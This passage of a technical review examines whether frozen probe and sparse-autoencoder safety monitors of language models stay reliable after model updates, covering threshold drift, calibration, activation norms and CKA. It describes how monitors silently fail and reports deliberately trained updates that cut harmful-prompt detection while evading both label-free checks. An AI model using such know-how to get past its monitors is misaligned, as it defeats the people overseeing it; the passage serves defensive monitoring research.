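| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | Aegis | 2.2 | 41% → 54% | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | Aegis | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | +0.004 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to chat | Aegis | 3.1 | 38% → 57% | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.000 |

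Eight of the nine comparisons fail closed. In the worst comparison, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table averages the ratios from the 1,000 splits, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages.) The AUC there fell by 0.0058, the largest change in either phase.

Phase 2 covered nine updates, all on WildGuardMix. Four were new versions of chat models, and five were single steps in the training of one chat model.

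| Phase 2 update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | −0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | −0.001 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | −0.004 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | −0.001 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to training on example answers | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | +0.003 |
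| OLMo-2-7B, example answers to preferences | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B, preferences to final model | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| Tulu-3-8B, example answers to preferences | 0.8 | 83% → 78% | −0.001 |
| Tulu-3-8B, preferences to final model | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.000 |

Two of these nine fail closed and one fails open. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 comparisons is stale.

Whenever the monitor failed closed, it also caught more harmful prompts, so the update's drawback was extra alarms. The Mistral chat update instead halved detection, even though the monitor's AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. This is the only such case among the 18, and one case is too few to say how often updates do this. Some evidence suggests that compression can have a similar effect. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts after two of every four model weights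 were set to zero.

The large changes are well beyond measurement error, since running the same model on two types of graphics card changed the ratio by at most 0.3%. The ratios just above 2 are less certain, because the range across the 1,000 splits includes 2 for four of the ten fail-closed comparisons. Even on the old model, the choice of benign prompts causes a threshold to miss its target somewhat, so Shire and Kim also tested whether each frozen threshold missed by clearly more on the new model. With a 1% target, only two of the seven updates they tested on Aegis, Mistral and Gemma-2 showed a clearly larger miss. With a 5% target, where more prompts determine the threshold, six of the seven did. The rate also at least doubled in seven of the nine Phase 1 comparisons when they used a small neural network instead of a linear probe, so the problem is not specific to linear probes.

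The measured change in false positives also depends on which benign prompts the owner tests. After the Phi-3 update, the false-positive rate on WildGuardMix rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe but harmful-sounding prompts 2.2 times as often. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, a layer-16 probe flagged 48% of these prompts, up from 5%. Tsatsos's frozen probes, which kept their AUC, also flagged more such prompts on distilled successors.

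### Why the two phases' counts are not comparable

Eight of nine comparisons failed in Phase 1 and three of nine in Phase 2. It is tempting to conclude that turning a base model into a chat model disturbs a threshold more than later updates do. But several other things changed between the phases:

- **Input:** Phase 1 used raw text even for chat models. In Phase 2, the chat models received their templates.
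- **Tokens:** the Phase 1 probe averaged over all tokens, and the Phase 2 probe over the user's words only.
- **Data:** Phase 1 mostly used Aegis, and Phase 2 used only WildGuardMix.
- **Selection:** Shire and Kim chose the Phase 2 updates by a rule they had fixed before they had any Phase 2 test scores. The Phase 1 updates followed no such rule.

The choice of tokens can reverse the direction of the failure. When Shire and Kim moved the Phase 2 probes to the last token of the template, the ratio fell from 2.3 to 0.5 for the Llama chat update and from 1.0 to 0.2 for the Qwen update. Three comparisons then failed open, and none failed closed any longer. They also reselected the layer for these probes, so the token position may not be the only cause.

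Other evidence makes this conclusion plausible. The concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Apertus-8B found that a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate drifted less when the update started from a model that had already had post-training. In Phase 2, the step from the OLMo-2 base model raised the false-positive rate 5.9-fold, and the next two steps hardly changed it. However, that first step also introduced the chat template, so the Phase 2 result does not settle the question.

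Shire and Kim's adapters allow a better-controlled comparison because they share one base model, Mistral-7B v0.1, and one input format. The false-positive rate depended on the training data. After 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it was 1.6 times its target. The safety data also raised the rate more after 100 and 400 steps, but the increase was largest after 25. Each dataset had a single training run, so the experiment does not show how much the result would vary between runs.

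### Estimating the new rate from a mean and a spread

Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with only two properties of the benign scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Their two-moment model works as follows:

1. Score a set of benign prompts on the old model and compute the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
2. Score the same prompts on the new model and compute μ₁ and σ₁.
3. Replace each old score x with μ₁ + (x − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀.
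4. Count the share of these replaced scores that reach T, and divide it by the old false-positive rate.

In the invented example above, where the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, an old score of 1.52 becomes 2.326. Every benign prompt that previously scored between 1.52 and 2.326 therefore becomes a new false alarm. This calculation shifts and stretches the old scores but keeps the shape of their distribution, so it doesn't require a bell curve.

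Before they had any Phase 2 test scores, Shire and Kim predicted that the modelled ratio would be within a factor of 1.5 of the measured one in at least 80% of 63 cases (nine updates at seven layers each). It was in 57 cases (90.5%). Many of these were easy because the rate had barely changed. Of the 22 cases in which the rate moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the model matched 17. A version that used only the change in the mean matched 9 of these 22, so the change in spread matters too. The two-moment model can explain a change after the fact but can't forecast it, because it requires the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces.

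The **estimated-rate check** turns the same idea into a test that an owner can run after an update. It uses the stored benign prompts that set the threshold and needs no harmful ones. The check treats the scores as a bell curve and computes

G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where Φ̄(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies above z. Shire and Kim average G over their five probes. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For the invented update, G is 0.064/0.01 = 6.4, so the owner gets a warning. To test the check fairly, Shire and Kim computed G on one set of benign prompts and the true change in the false-positive rate on another.

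### How the checks compare

Shire and Kim compared this check with several others on 156 Phase 1 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | What it uses | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC rule: AUC fell by 0.05 or more, or is below 0.70 | Labelled harmful and benign prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
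| Estimated rate | Mean and spread of benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | Number of benign scores at or above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Whole distribution of benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUC rule that Shire and Kim built from Duan's criteria misses nearly all the damage because the damage seldom changes how the probe ranks inputs. Their test was a fair check of whether AUC can detect threshold drift, but Duan designed the criteria for a different failure.

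The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, here those of the benign scores before and after the update. It responds to a change anywhere in the distribution, which is a weakness because it can flag harmless updates. If an update raises all benign scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the largest gap is about 0.08, which is statistically significant at the 5% level with 1,000 scores from each period. Yet the false-positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.7%, which does not count as damage.

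When damage is rare, a larger share of a check's warnings are false. About two-thirds of the 156 combinations were damaged, which is probably a higher share than most owners will face. If only one update in ten did damage and the error rates stayed the same, half of the estimated-rate check's warnings and about four-fifths of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's would be false.

Counting the benign prompts above T works about as well as the estimate. The estimate works better when the owner has few prompts, because it uses all the scores, not only those near the threshold. With 200 stored prompts, it separated damaged from undamaged cases better than the count did.

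The estimate's weak point is its reliance on a bell curve. When Shire and Kim added artificial shifts to all the scores, the check still flagged 95.1% of damaged cases but cleared only 56.8% of undamaged ones. At least four-fifths of the false warnings came from downward shifts. In eight of the nine Phase 1 comparisons, the new benign scores had more extremely high values than a bell curve predicts, which could explain why the check overstated the fall in false positives. But this explanation failed one of the four tests Shire and Kim had set for it.

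No check on benign scores can detect an update that lowers only the scores of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim deliberately trained such updates as attacks, each aimed at one of three categories of harm. For one category, three of five attacks cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the AUC rule or the estimated-rate check. A further check on labelled harmful prompts caught all three, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack results.

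Some of these results are stronger than others because Shire and Kim predicted them in advance, in dated entries in a private repository.

| Result | Predicted in advance? |
|---|---|
| Number of comparisons that fail closed or open | No; they chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first Phase 1 scores |
| Two-moment model fits Phase 2 and beats the mean alone | Yes, and it did |
| Estimated-rate check beats the AUC rule | No |
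| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test clears fewer undamaged cases than the estimated-rate check | Yes, and it did |
| PKU-SafeRLHF does more damage than Alpaca | Yes, and it did |
| Damage does not shrink with more adapter training | Yes, but it did |
| No single attacker evades both the AUC rule and the estimated-rate check | Yes, but one did |

Of the 107 predictions in their registry, 69 held, 32 did not, and the other six had no clear outcome or were never tested. The 32 reported failures are a reason to trust that they did not select only the predictions that came true.

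### When the probabilities drift

Some owners use a probe's score as a probability as well as to trigger alarms. A logistic probe converts its score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If these probabilities are calibrated, about 80% of the prompts with p near 0.8 are harmful.

To check this, the owner sorts labelled prompts into bins by p and plots the share of harmful prompts in each bin against the bin's average p. The result is called a reliability curve, and for a calibrated probe it follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by the number of prompts in each bin. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, writes it as

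ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |conf_b − acc_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N prompts, conf_b is their average p and acc_b is the share of them that are harmful. Suppose 900 prompts have an average p of 0.05 and 3% of them are harmful, while 100 have an average p of 0.8 and 60% are harmful. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038.

Calibration and the false-positive rate at T can drift separately. Suppose the threshold is at s = 0, where p = 0.5, and an update doubles every score. No prompt crosses the threshold, so the alarms stay the same. But prompts that had p = 0.73 now have p = 0.88, although they are no more likely to be harmful.

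An update can also raise the false-positive rate substantially while barely changing the ECE. Suppose it moves 500 of 10,000 benign prompts from a p of 0.48 to 0.52, across the alarm threshold. The false-positive rate rises by five percentage points. If no other prompts share their bins, the ECE rises by only 500 × 0.04/10,000 = 0.002.

Harmful prompts are usually rare, so an ECE computed over all prompts can also hide a collapse in detection. Biswas proves that if a detector gives m harmful inputs out of N total inputs a probability close to zero, those m inputs add at most m/N to the ECE. If ten prompts in 10,000 are harmful and an update lowers their probabilities from 0.9 to 0.01, the monitor may miss all ten, but they add at most 0.001 to the ECE.

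Biswas found a large gap of this kind in Prompt-Guard-2, a text classifier that detects prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model processes). On documents with harmful injections, its ECE was 0.062 over all inputs and 0.907 over the attacks alone. The second figure measures how far the average p lies below 1, so even a perfectly calibrated detector scores badly on it when attacks are hard to recognise. It also doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier misses. Prompt-Guard-2 gave the attacks an average p of only about 0.09 but still caught 78% of them, because its threshold was 0.004.

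A language model that Biswas used as a judge had the opposite problem. Biswas set its threshold to flag 1% of benign stand-alone prompts, then tested it on documents, some of which contained instructions that hijack a model's task. The judge's AUC was 0.909, but at that threshold it flagged only 0.1% of benign documents and missed 80.5% of the attacks. This experiment changed the inputs while keeping the detector fixed.

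Updates seem to affect calibration in a similar way. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. Further training mostly shifted the probes' scores by a constant, which preserved the rankings but not the calibration.

### A high AUC does not guarantee detection when few false alarms are allowed

A probe with a high AUC may catch few harmful prompts even if its threshold is perfectly placed. AUC averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, so the range from 0 to 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to it. A probe could therefore catch nothing at a 1% false-positive rate and still have an AUC of 0.99.

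Real probes are less extreme, but they can still have a high AUC and miss most harmful cases at a low false-positive rate. Before any update, Shire and Kim's probes had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.92 on Aegis but caught only 37% to 42% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Their preferred design had an average AUC above 0.95 on development data. On the test data, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They conclude that such probes are better suited to choosing which conversations need a closer look than to blocking users directly.

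In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (October 2026), Gao examined the problem at false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%. Gao chose each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate would stay within budget on new cases like those used to set the threshold. The joint monitors in the table combine activations with information from the visible text.

| Task and monitor | AUC | Caught, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget | Actual false alarms, 10% budget |
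|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, joint | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Future refusals, joint | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Agent obeys an injected instruction, joint | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| Agent obeys an injected instruction, average activation | 0.922 | 0% | 11% | 0% |

Part of the shortfall on high-stakes inputs comes from the high threshold. Gao had only 69 benign cases with which to set it, so it had to be cautious, and the actual false-alarm rate was far below the budget.

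In the agent results, the monitor with the highest AUC caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% budget. Its AUC of 0.922 measures how well it ranks single attempts at a task, whereas an alarm in Gao's test covers a case of ten attempts and goes off if any one of them reaches the threshold. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of ten independent attempts raises at least one false alarm in about 40% of cases. An owner who monitors agents therefore needs to set and check the threshold for all attempts at a task together.

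Thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% for the monitors that used the last token's activation, alone or with text. The model was the same throughout, but the test tasks differed from those used to set the thresholds.

A probe's AUC can fall while its detection rate at a given false-alarm limit rises. In an exploratory test on the refusal task, Gao trained a probe to do well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals, up from 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for a 5% limit lowered detection there from 72% to 57%.

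Updates can widen this gap, as they did for Duan's high-stakes probe. For the harmfulness probe, too, the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 0.100, about four times as much as the AUC. Duan used the same false-positive rate before and after the update, so a badly placed threshold does not explain the loss, and an owner who moved the threshold to restore the 1% rate would still catch fewer harmful prompts than before.

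## What do activation norms and directions reveal before any labels are used?

An owner can compare the old and new models' activations on the canary set without knowing which prompts are harmful. Owners usually compare the activations' norms (their lengths) and directions. Both comparisons take little compute and can show that an update has changed almost nothing. They are much less reliable for showing that a monitor has failed, because a probe uses only each activation's component along one direction, and a large change can leave that component the same.

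### What scaling and shifting do to a monitor

Suppose an update turns every activation x into cx + δ, where c is a positive number and δ is the same vector for every prompt. A probe that used to compute w·x + b now computes

w·(cx + δ) + b = c(w·x) + w·δ + b.

The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the scores move relative to the threshold. In the earlier example, a probe with w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −1 and T = 1.5 gives the activation (1.5, 0.5, 1) a score of 3 − 1 = 2. If an update shrinks every activation by 20%, the score drops to 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 and the probe no longer flags the prompt. If an update instead adds the same vector δ to every activation, each score changes by w·δ. A shift of δ = (1, 2, 0) changes no scores, while the much shorter δ = (−0.3, 0, 0) lowers every score by 0.6.

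Real updates shift the activations of different prompts by different amounts. The ranking gets worse once w·δ varies between prompts by about as much as harmful and benign scores differ.

SAE latents can be more sensitive to scale than probes, because many of them fire only just above zero. Suppose a latent has w·x = 5 and an offset of −4.8, so its value is 0.2. A 5% fall in norm lowers w·x to 4.75, and the latent switches off. A 5% rise more than doubles its value, to 0.45, and switches on latents with the same offset whose w·x was just below 4.8. The average number of active latents per token (L0) can therefore rise after an update that only lengthens the activations. A TopK SAE without offsets avoids this problem because it keeps the same K latents at any scale, and its reconstruction scales with the activation.

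### Old constants on new activations

A frozen probe still rescales each coordinate i with the old model's mean m_i and standard deviation s_i. If the update moves the coordinate's average to m_i′, the average score moves by

Σ_i w_i (m_i′ − m_i)/s_i.

Small shifts in many coordinates can add up to a large change in a probe's score. Suppose a probe has 4,096 weights of size 0.01 and each coordinate's average moves by 0.05 standard deviations. If every move has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by about 2. If the signs are unrelated, the moves mostly cancel and the typical change is about 0.03.

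Shire and Kim measured these shifts for their adapters on Mistral-7B v0.1. The table gives the length of the shift in the average benign activation, in old standard deviations, and the cosine between this shift and the probe's weights. Multiplying the two gives the part of the shift that lies along the weights. All figures are for layer 12.

| Training data and steps | Length of shift | Cosine with probe | Shift along probe | Change in harmful prompts caught |
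|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 25 | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 | +4 points |
| Alpaca, 100 | 17.5 | −0.001 | −0.02 | +3 points |
| Alpaca, 400 | 16.1 | −0.003 | −0.05 | +3 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 25 | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.09 | +27 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 100 | 22.3 | 0.035 | 0.78 | +11 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 400 | 25.1 | 0.046 | 1.16 | +19 points |

Every shift is nearly perpendicular to the probe. Even a cosine of 0.041 corresponds to an angle of about 88°, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of 0.012 with the probe. But the safety adapters' shifts are long enough that a small cosine still moves the scores. Length alone is a poor guide to how much the probe's behaviour changes. After 25 steps on Alpaca, the average activation had moved further than after 100 or 400 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the probe's behaviour had changed much less.

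Replacing the old constants with new ones can correct the mismatch, but only if the new reference prompts have the same mix of harmful and benign as the old ones. Shire and Kim re-estimated each coordinate's mean and standard deviation on the updated model and kept the weights and threshold. When they used the probe's own training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. When they used simulated traffic that was 1% harmful, the rate was 5 to 10 times its target on Aegis and more than 20 times on WildGuardMix, and the correction did worse than no correction in eight of nine comparisons. This happened because the original means lay between the two classes, so benign prompts used to fall on the negative side of zero. A mostly benign reference moves them to zero, which raises their scores.

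SAEs often use a similar constant, which scales activations so that their average norm is √p, where p is the number of coordinates. For p = 4,096, the target is 64, so if the old model's average norm was 16, the factor is 4. If the new model's average norm is 20 and the factor stays at 4, the SAE's inputs have an average norm of 80, which has the same effect as c = 1.25 above.

Recomputing the scaling factor corrects for a uniform change in scale, but a few extreme tokens can distort the average. Suppose 199 tokens have a norm of 10 and one has a norm of 2,000, for an average of about 20. If the update halves the largest norm, the average drops to about 15. The recomputed factor then enlarges the other 199 activations by a third, even though the update did not change them. Comparing median norms avoids this error.

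### A few tokens with enormous norms

In a language model, one coordinate can add far more to a token's squared norm than thousands of typical coordinates combined. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "massive activation" for a single coordinate whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. That one coordinate adds about 6.9 million to its token's squared norm, while 4,095 coordinates at the median would add 164.

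Massive activations appear in a few fixed coordinates and on a few kinds of token. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear on the first token and on the first full stop or newline, and they keep almost the same value from layer 2 to layer 30, whatever the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, but replacing each with its average value left accuracy unchanged. Massive activations therefore act as constants that carry almost no information about the prompt, but they can dominate any statistic that includes them.

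A constant value in one coordinate of the first token's activation can also affect a probe that averages over all tokens. A value of 2,600 adds 130 to that coordinate's average over a 20-token prompt and 13 over a 200-token prompt, so the average mostly depends on prompt length. If an update changes the constant, the probe's scores may shift by an amount that also depends on prompt length.

No single cut-off for an "outlier" suits every model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. Outliers can also depend on how the input is formatted. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the input began with the special start-of-text token. If new software dropped that token, norms in these models would collapse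 even if the weights were identical, so the first thing to check after a sudden change in norms is whether both models received the same tokens.

In 2024, researchers found outliers when they applied SAEs trained on base models to the matching chat models. They scaled the activations, set a norm threshold by hand for each model family, and checked which of 100,000 tokens exceeded it.

| Model | Share of tokens above threshold | Which tokens |
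|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, base | 0.05% | All start-of-text |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, chat | 0.17% | 29% start-of-text, the rest within the first ten positions |
| Gemma 2B (first version), base and chat | 0.19% | All start-of-text |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.19% | 63% start-of-text, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 0.22% | 53% start-of-text, 46% newline |

These few tokens greatly reduced the old SAE's explained variance but had little effect on loss recovered, which measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations. On the Mistral chat model, the reconstruction explained 60.9% of the activations' variance without the outliers and 32.2% with them, while loss recovered fell only from 98.9% to 98.4%. On the Qwen chat model with outliers included, explained variance was −160%, meaning that the reconstruction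 was further from the activations than a constant average, yet loss recovered was still 93%.

An SAE can learn to reconstruct the outliers. One trained on the Mistral chat model explained 69% of the variance whether or not the outliers were included. The old SAE had learned the base model's outliers, which differed from the chat model's. On Qwen, chat training produced outliers on tokens that had none before.

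An owner should therefore compute each statistic with and without outliers. If the monitor reads only the user's words, a bad reconstruction of the start-of-text token may not matter. Choosing the excluded positions on the old model and keeping them fixed is safer than applying a norm cut-off to each model, because the cut-off will exclude different tokens if the update changes the norms. Dropping the first position is not always enough. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that doing so cut the share of variance along a single direction from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

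### How far can a direction rotate before a probe fails?

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match, regardless of their lengths. Tsatsos used it to measure how far training had rotated the "safety direction", which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. Distillation rotated it by 30.5° to 35.1° and instruction tuning by 17.1° to 33.6°. The frozen probes kept their AUC despite these large rotations, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 for the five rotations above 30°, and rose by 0.006 and 0.027 for the two smallest, both about 17°.

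To test whether training had rotated the safety direction more than other directions, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from all the ways to divide the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the controls rotated about as much as the safety direction. The safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group splits in three model families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth, and the prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of about 30° is therefore normal for these distilled models and is not a sign that safety training has damaged the signal.

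Simple geometry gives an estimate of how much class separation a frozen probe should lose after a rotation. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, with their centres a distance D apart. Along a probe direction at an angle θ to the line between the centres, the centres are D cos θ apart and the spread is unchanged. The probe should therefore keep a fraction cos θ of the class separation d′ that a refit probe would achieve. The table compares this estimate with what the frozen probes kept on the distilled models.

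| Base model | Rotation | Predicted share (cos θ) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Even the predicted loss would lower AUC only modestly. For the distilled Llama model, a refit probe reached an AUC of 0.930, and keeping 82% of the separation would give about 0.886. The frozen probe's measured AUC was 0.897.

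All four probes kept more than predicted. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it cannot change the score. The evidence is weak because each share has a margin of error of at least 0.11 and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent pattern.

A direction can also rotate because training adds signal. Suppose the old model separates the classes by the vector (2, 0) and the probe reads the first coordinate. If training adds a second cue and the separation becomes (2, 1.2), the direction turns by 31°. The frozen probe still measures a separation of 2, but a refit probe could use both cues and measure 2.33. This would fit Tsatsos's results, in which refit probes on all eight successors beat the old probes' scores on the base models.

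Rescaling the coordinates can change the angle between two vectors considerably. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, because the first coordinate is much larger than the others. Dividing that coordinate by 100 gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. Tsatsos therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before comparing them. Without this step, the cosine for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out.

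Comparing the old probe's weights with those of a refit probe is no better, because two probes can have different weights even when the underlying directions agree. The cosine similarity between the old and refit weights was only 0.67 to 0.77 on the distilled models, but Tsatsos did not measure how much two probes trained on the same model differ.

### Similarity may say more about SAEs

An SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, so movement in any direction can make its reconstruction worse. Overall similarity should therefore be a better guide for SAEs than for probes. A small experiment in a course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, gives some support for this. It compared two base models with their fine-tuned versions, one tuned for mathematics and the other for Python code.

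| Base model and fine-tuning | Average cosine between activations | SAE's explained variance, base → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.965 | 0.68 → 0.58 |
| Gemma-2B, Python code | 0.669 | 0.97 → −10.27 |

If the norms stay the same, the squared distance between the old and new activations is 2(1 − cos) times the squared norm. That is 7% of the squared norm at a cosine of 0.965 and 66% at 0.669, so the Gemma SAE received very different inputs.

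Two pairs of models are too few to establish a cut-off, and the project describes the link as anecdotal. Gemma also had an extra round of training because its Python version started from the chat model. The cosines were raw, so massive activations may have inflated some of them. In both pairs, the first token had a cosine near 1, which is expected if a large constant dominates its activation.

### Why CKA can stay near 1 when a monitor fails

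Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a measure that compares two whole sets of activations, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it:

1. Run the same n prompts through both models and store the activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per prompt.
2. Subtract each column's average.
3. Compute CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

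CKA takes the dot product between the activations for every pair of prompts in each model, then measures how similar the two resulting tables are. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

CKA works well for its original purpose of comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates aren't expected to match, but it can miss changes that break a frozen monitor. Subtracting the averages removes any common shift, the division removes any common scaling, and a rotation doesn't change dot products. An update that turns every x into cRx + δ, where R is a rotation or reflection, therefore gives a CKA of exactly 1. In the extreme case, the update reverses the sign of every activation. CKA is still 1, but a probe that had an AUC of 0.95 now ranks prompts backwards and has an AUC of 0.05.

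A low CKA is more informative. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that it shows a change in the relations between inputs, which a rotation alone cannot cause. The probe's own direction may still be intact.

Shire and Kim computed CKA at every layer they tested and took the lowest value for each comparison. The lowest value was 0.993 from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, although the frozen threshold's false-positive rate roughly tripled. It was 0.918 for the Mistral update that raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%, and it was at least 0.855 in all ten comparisons.

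CKA stays so high partly because small changes in the activations barely affect it. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which studies how system prompts change a model's computation, proves that a small change lowers CKA only in proportion to the square of the change's size. Making a change ten times smaller therefore makes its effect on CKA about a hundred times smaller, but its effect on a probe's score only ten times smaller.

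High-variance directions also dominate CKA. Suppose one direction holds 97% of the variance, and an update leaves it unchanged but replaces everything else with unrelated values. CKA is still at least 0.999, even though a probe that reads the other 3% has lost all its signal.

Small canary sets push CKA up further. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites work by Murphy and colleagues that found CKA is biased towards its maximum when there are few samples and many dimensions. For two unrelated sets of random noise, CKA is about p/(p + n), where p is the number of coordinates and n is the number of prompts. With 4,096 coordinates and 200 prompts, that is 0.95. The bias is smaller for real activations, which vary mainly along fewer directions, but an owner should still compute CKA on randomly re-paired prompts to find the value that indicates no similarity.

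Finally, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of the two models agree, averaged over many possible tasks. It doesn't measure how well a particular monitor works, because a frozen probe performs one task and its weights may no longer be the best ones for the new model.

### What an owner can settle without labels

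The table shows how the three measures respond to four simple changes, each applied to every activation.

| Change | Norm | Cosine with old activation | CKA | Frozen probe's ranking | Frozen probe's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink by 20% | Falls | 1 | 1 | Same | Can change |
| Shift along w | Usually changes | Below 1 | 1 | Same | Can change |
| Shift perpendicular to w | Usually changes | Below 1 | 1 | Same | Same |
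| Rotation of the whole space | Same | Below 1 | 1 | Can fail | Can change |

Shifts along w and perpendicular to w can give identical readings on all three measures, but only a shift along w affects the alarms. To tell them apart, the owner has to compute w·δ, the change in the prompt's score, for each canary prompt. This requires the probe's weights but no labels.

Very small changes are the exception, because they can show without further testing that a probe still works. A score cannot change by more than ‖w‖‖δ‖, where w is the probe's weight vector and δ is the change in the activation, both in the probe's standardised coordinates. If ‖w‖ is 2 and no canary activation moves by more than 0.05, no canary score changes by more than 0.1, so any canary prompt whose score was more than 0.1 from the threshold keeps its result. In a real case of this kind, Tsatsos's probe kept its AUC on the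 reinforcement-learning checkpoints, whose activations had moved by only 0.6% to 1.8% of their length.

Geometry can also help an owner with many monitors decide which to test first. Duan trained models to predict how much AUC each probe would lose, before anyone had run the updated model. The inputs included the kind of update, the property, the layer and the probe's old accuracy, along with geometric features such as the length of its weights and the distance between the class averages. Some of these inputs need the labels from the probe's original training. For kinds of update absent from the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a language model absent from the training data, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64. The geometric features contributed little, raising the correlation in one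 comparison from 0.681 to 0.703. Duan recommends using such predictions only to set the order of tests, and every monitor still has to be measured on the new model.

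## How much of the updated model's activations can the old SAE still explain?

Norms, cosines and CKA compare the two models' activations without using the monitor. For an SAE, the owner can also measure how well the frozen dictionary reconstructs the updated model's activations. This check also needs no labels, but its result depends heavily on how the owner calculates it.

### Explained variance and its baseline

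The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the SAE's squared error by the squared error of a trivial guess, the average activation:

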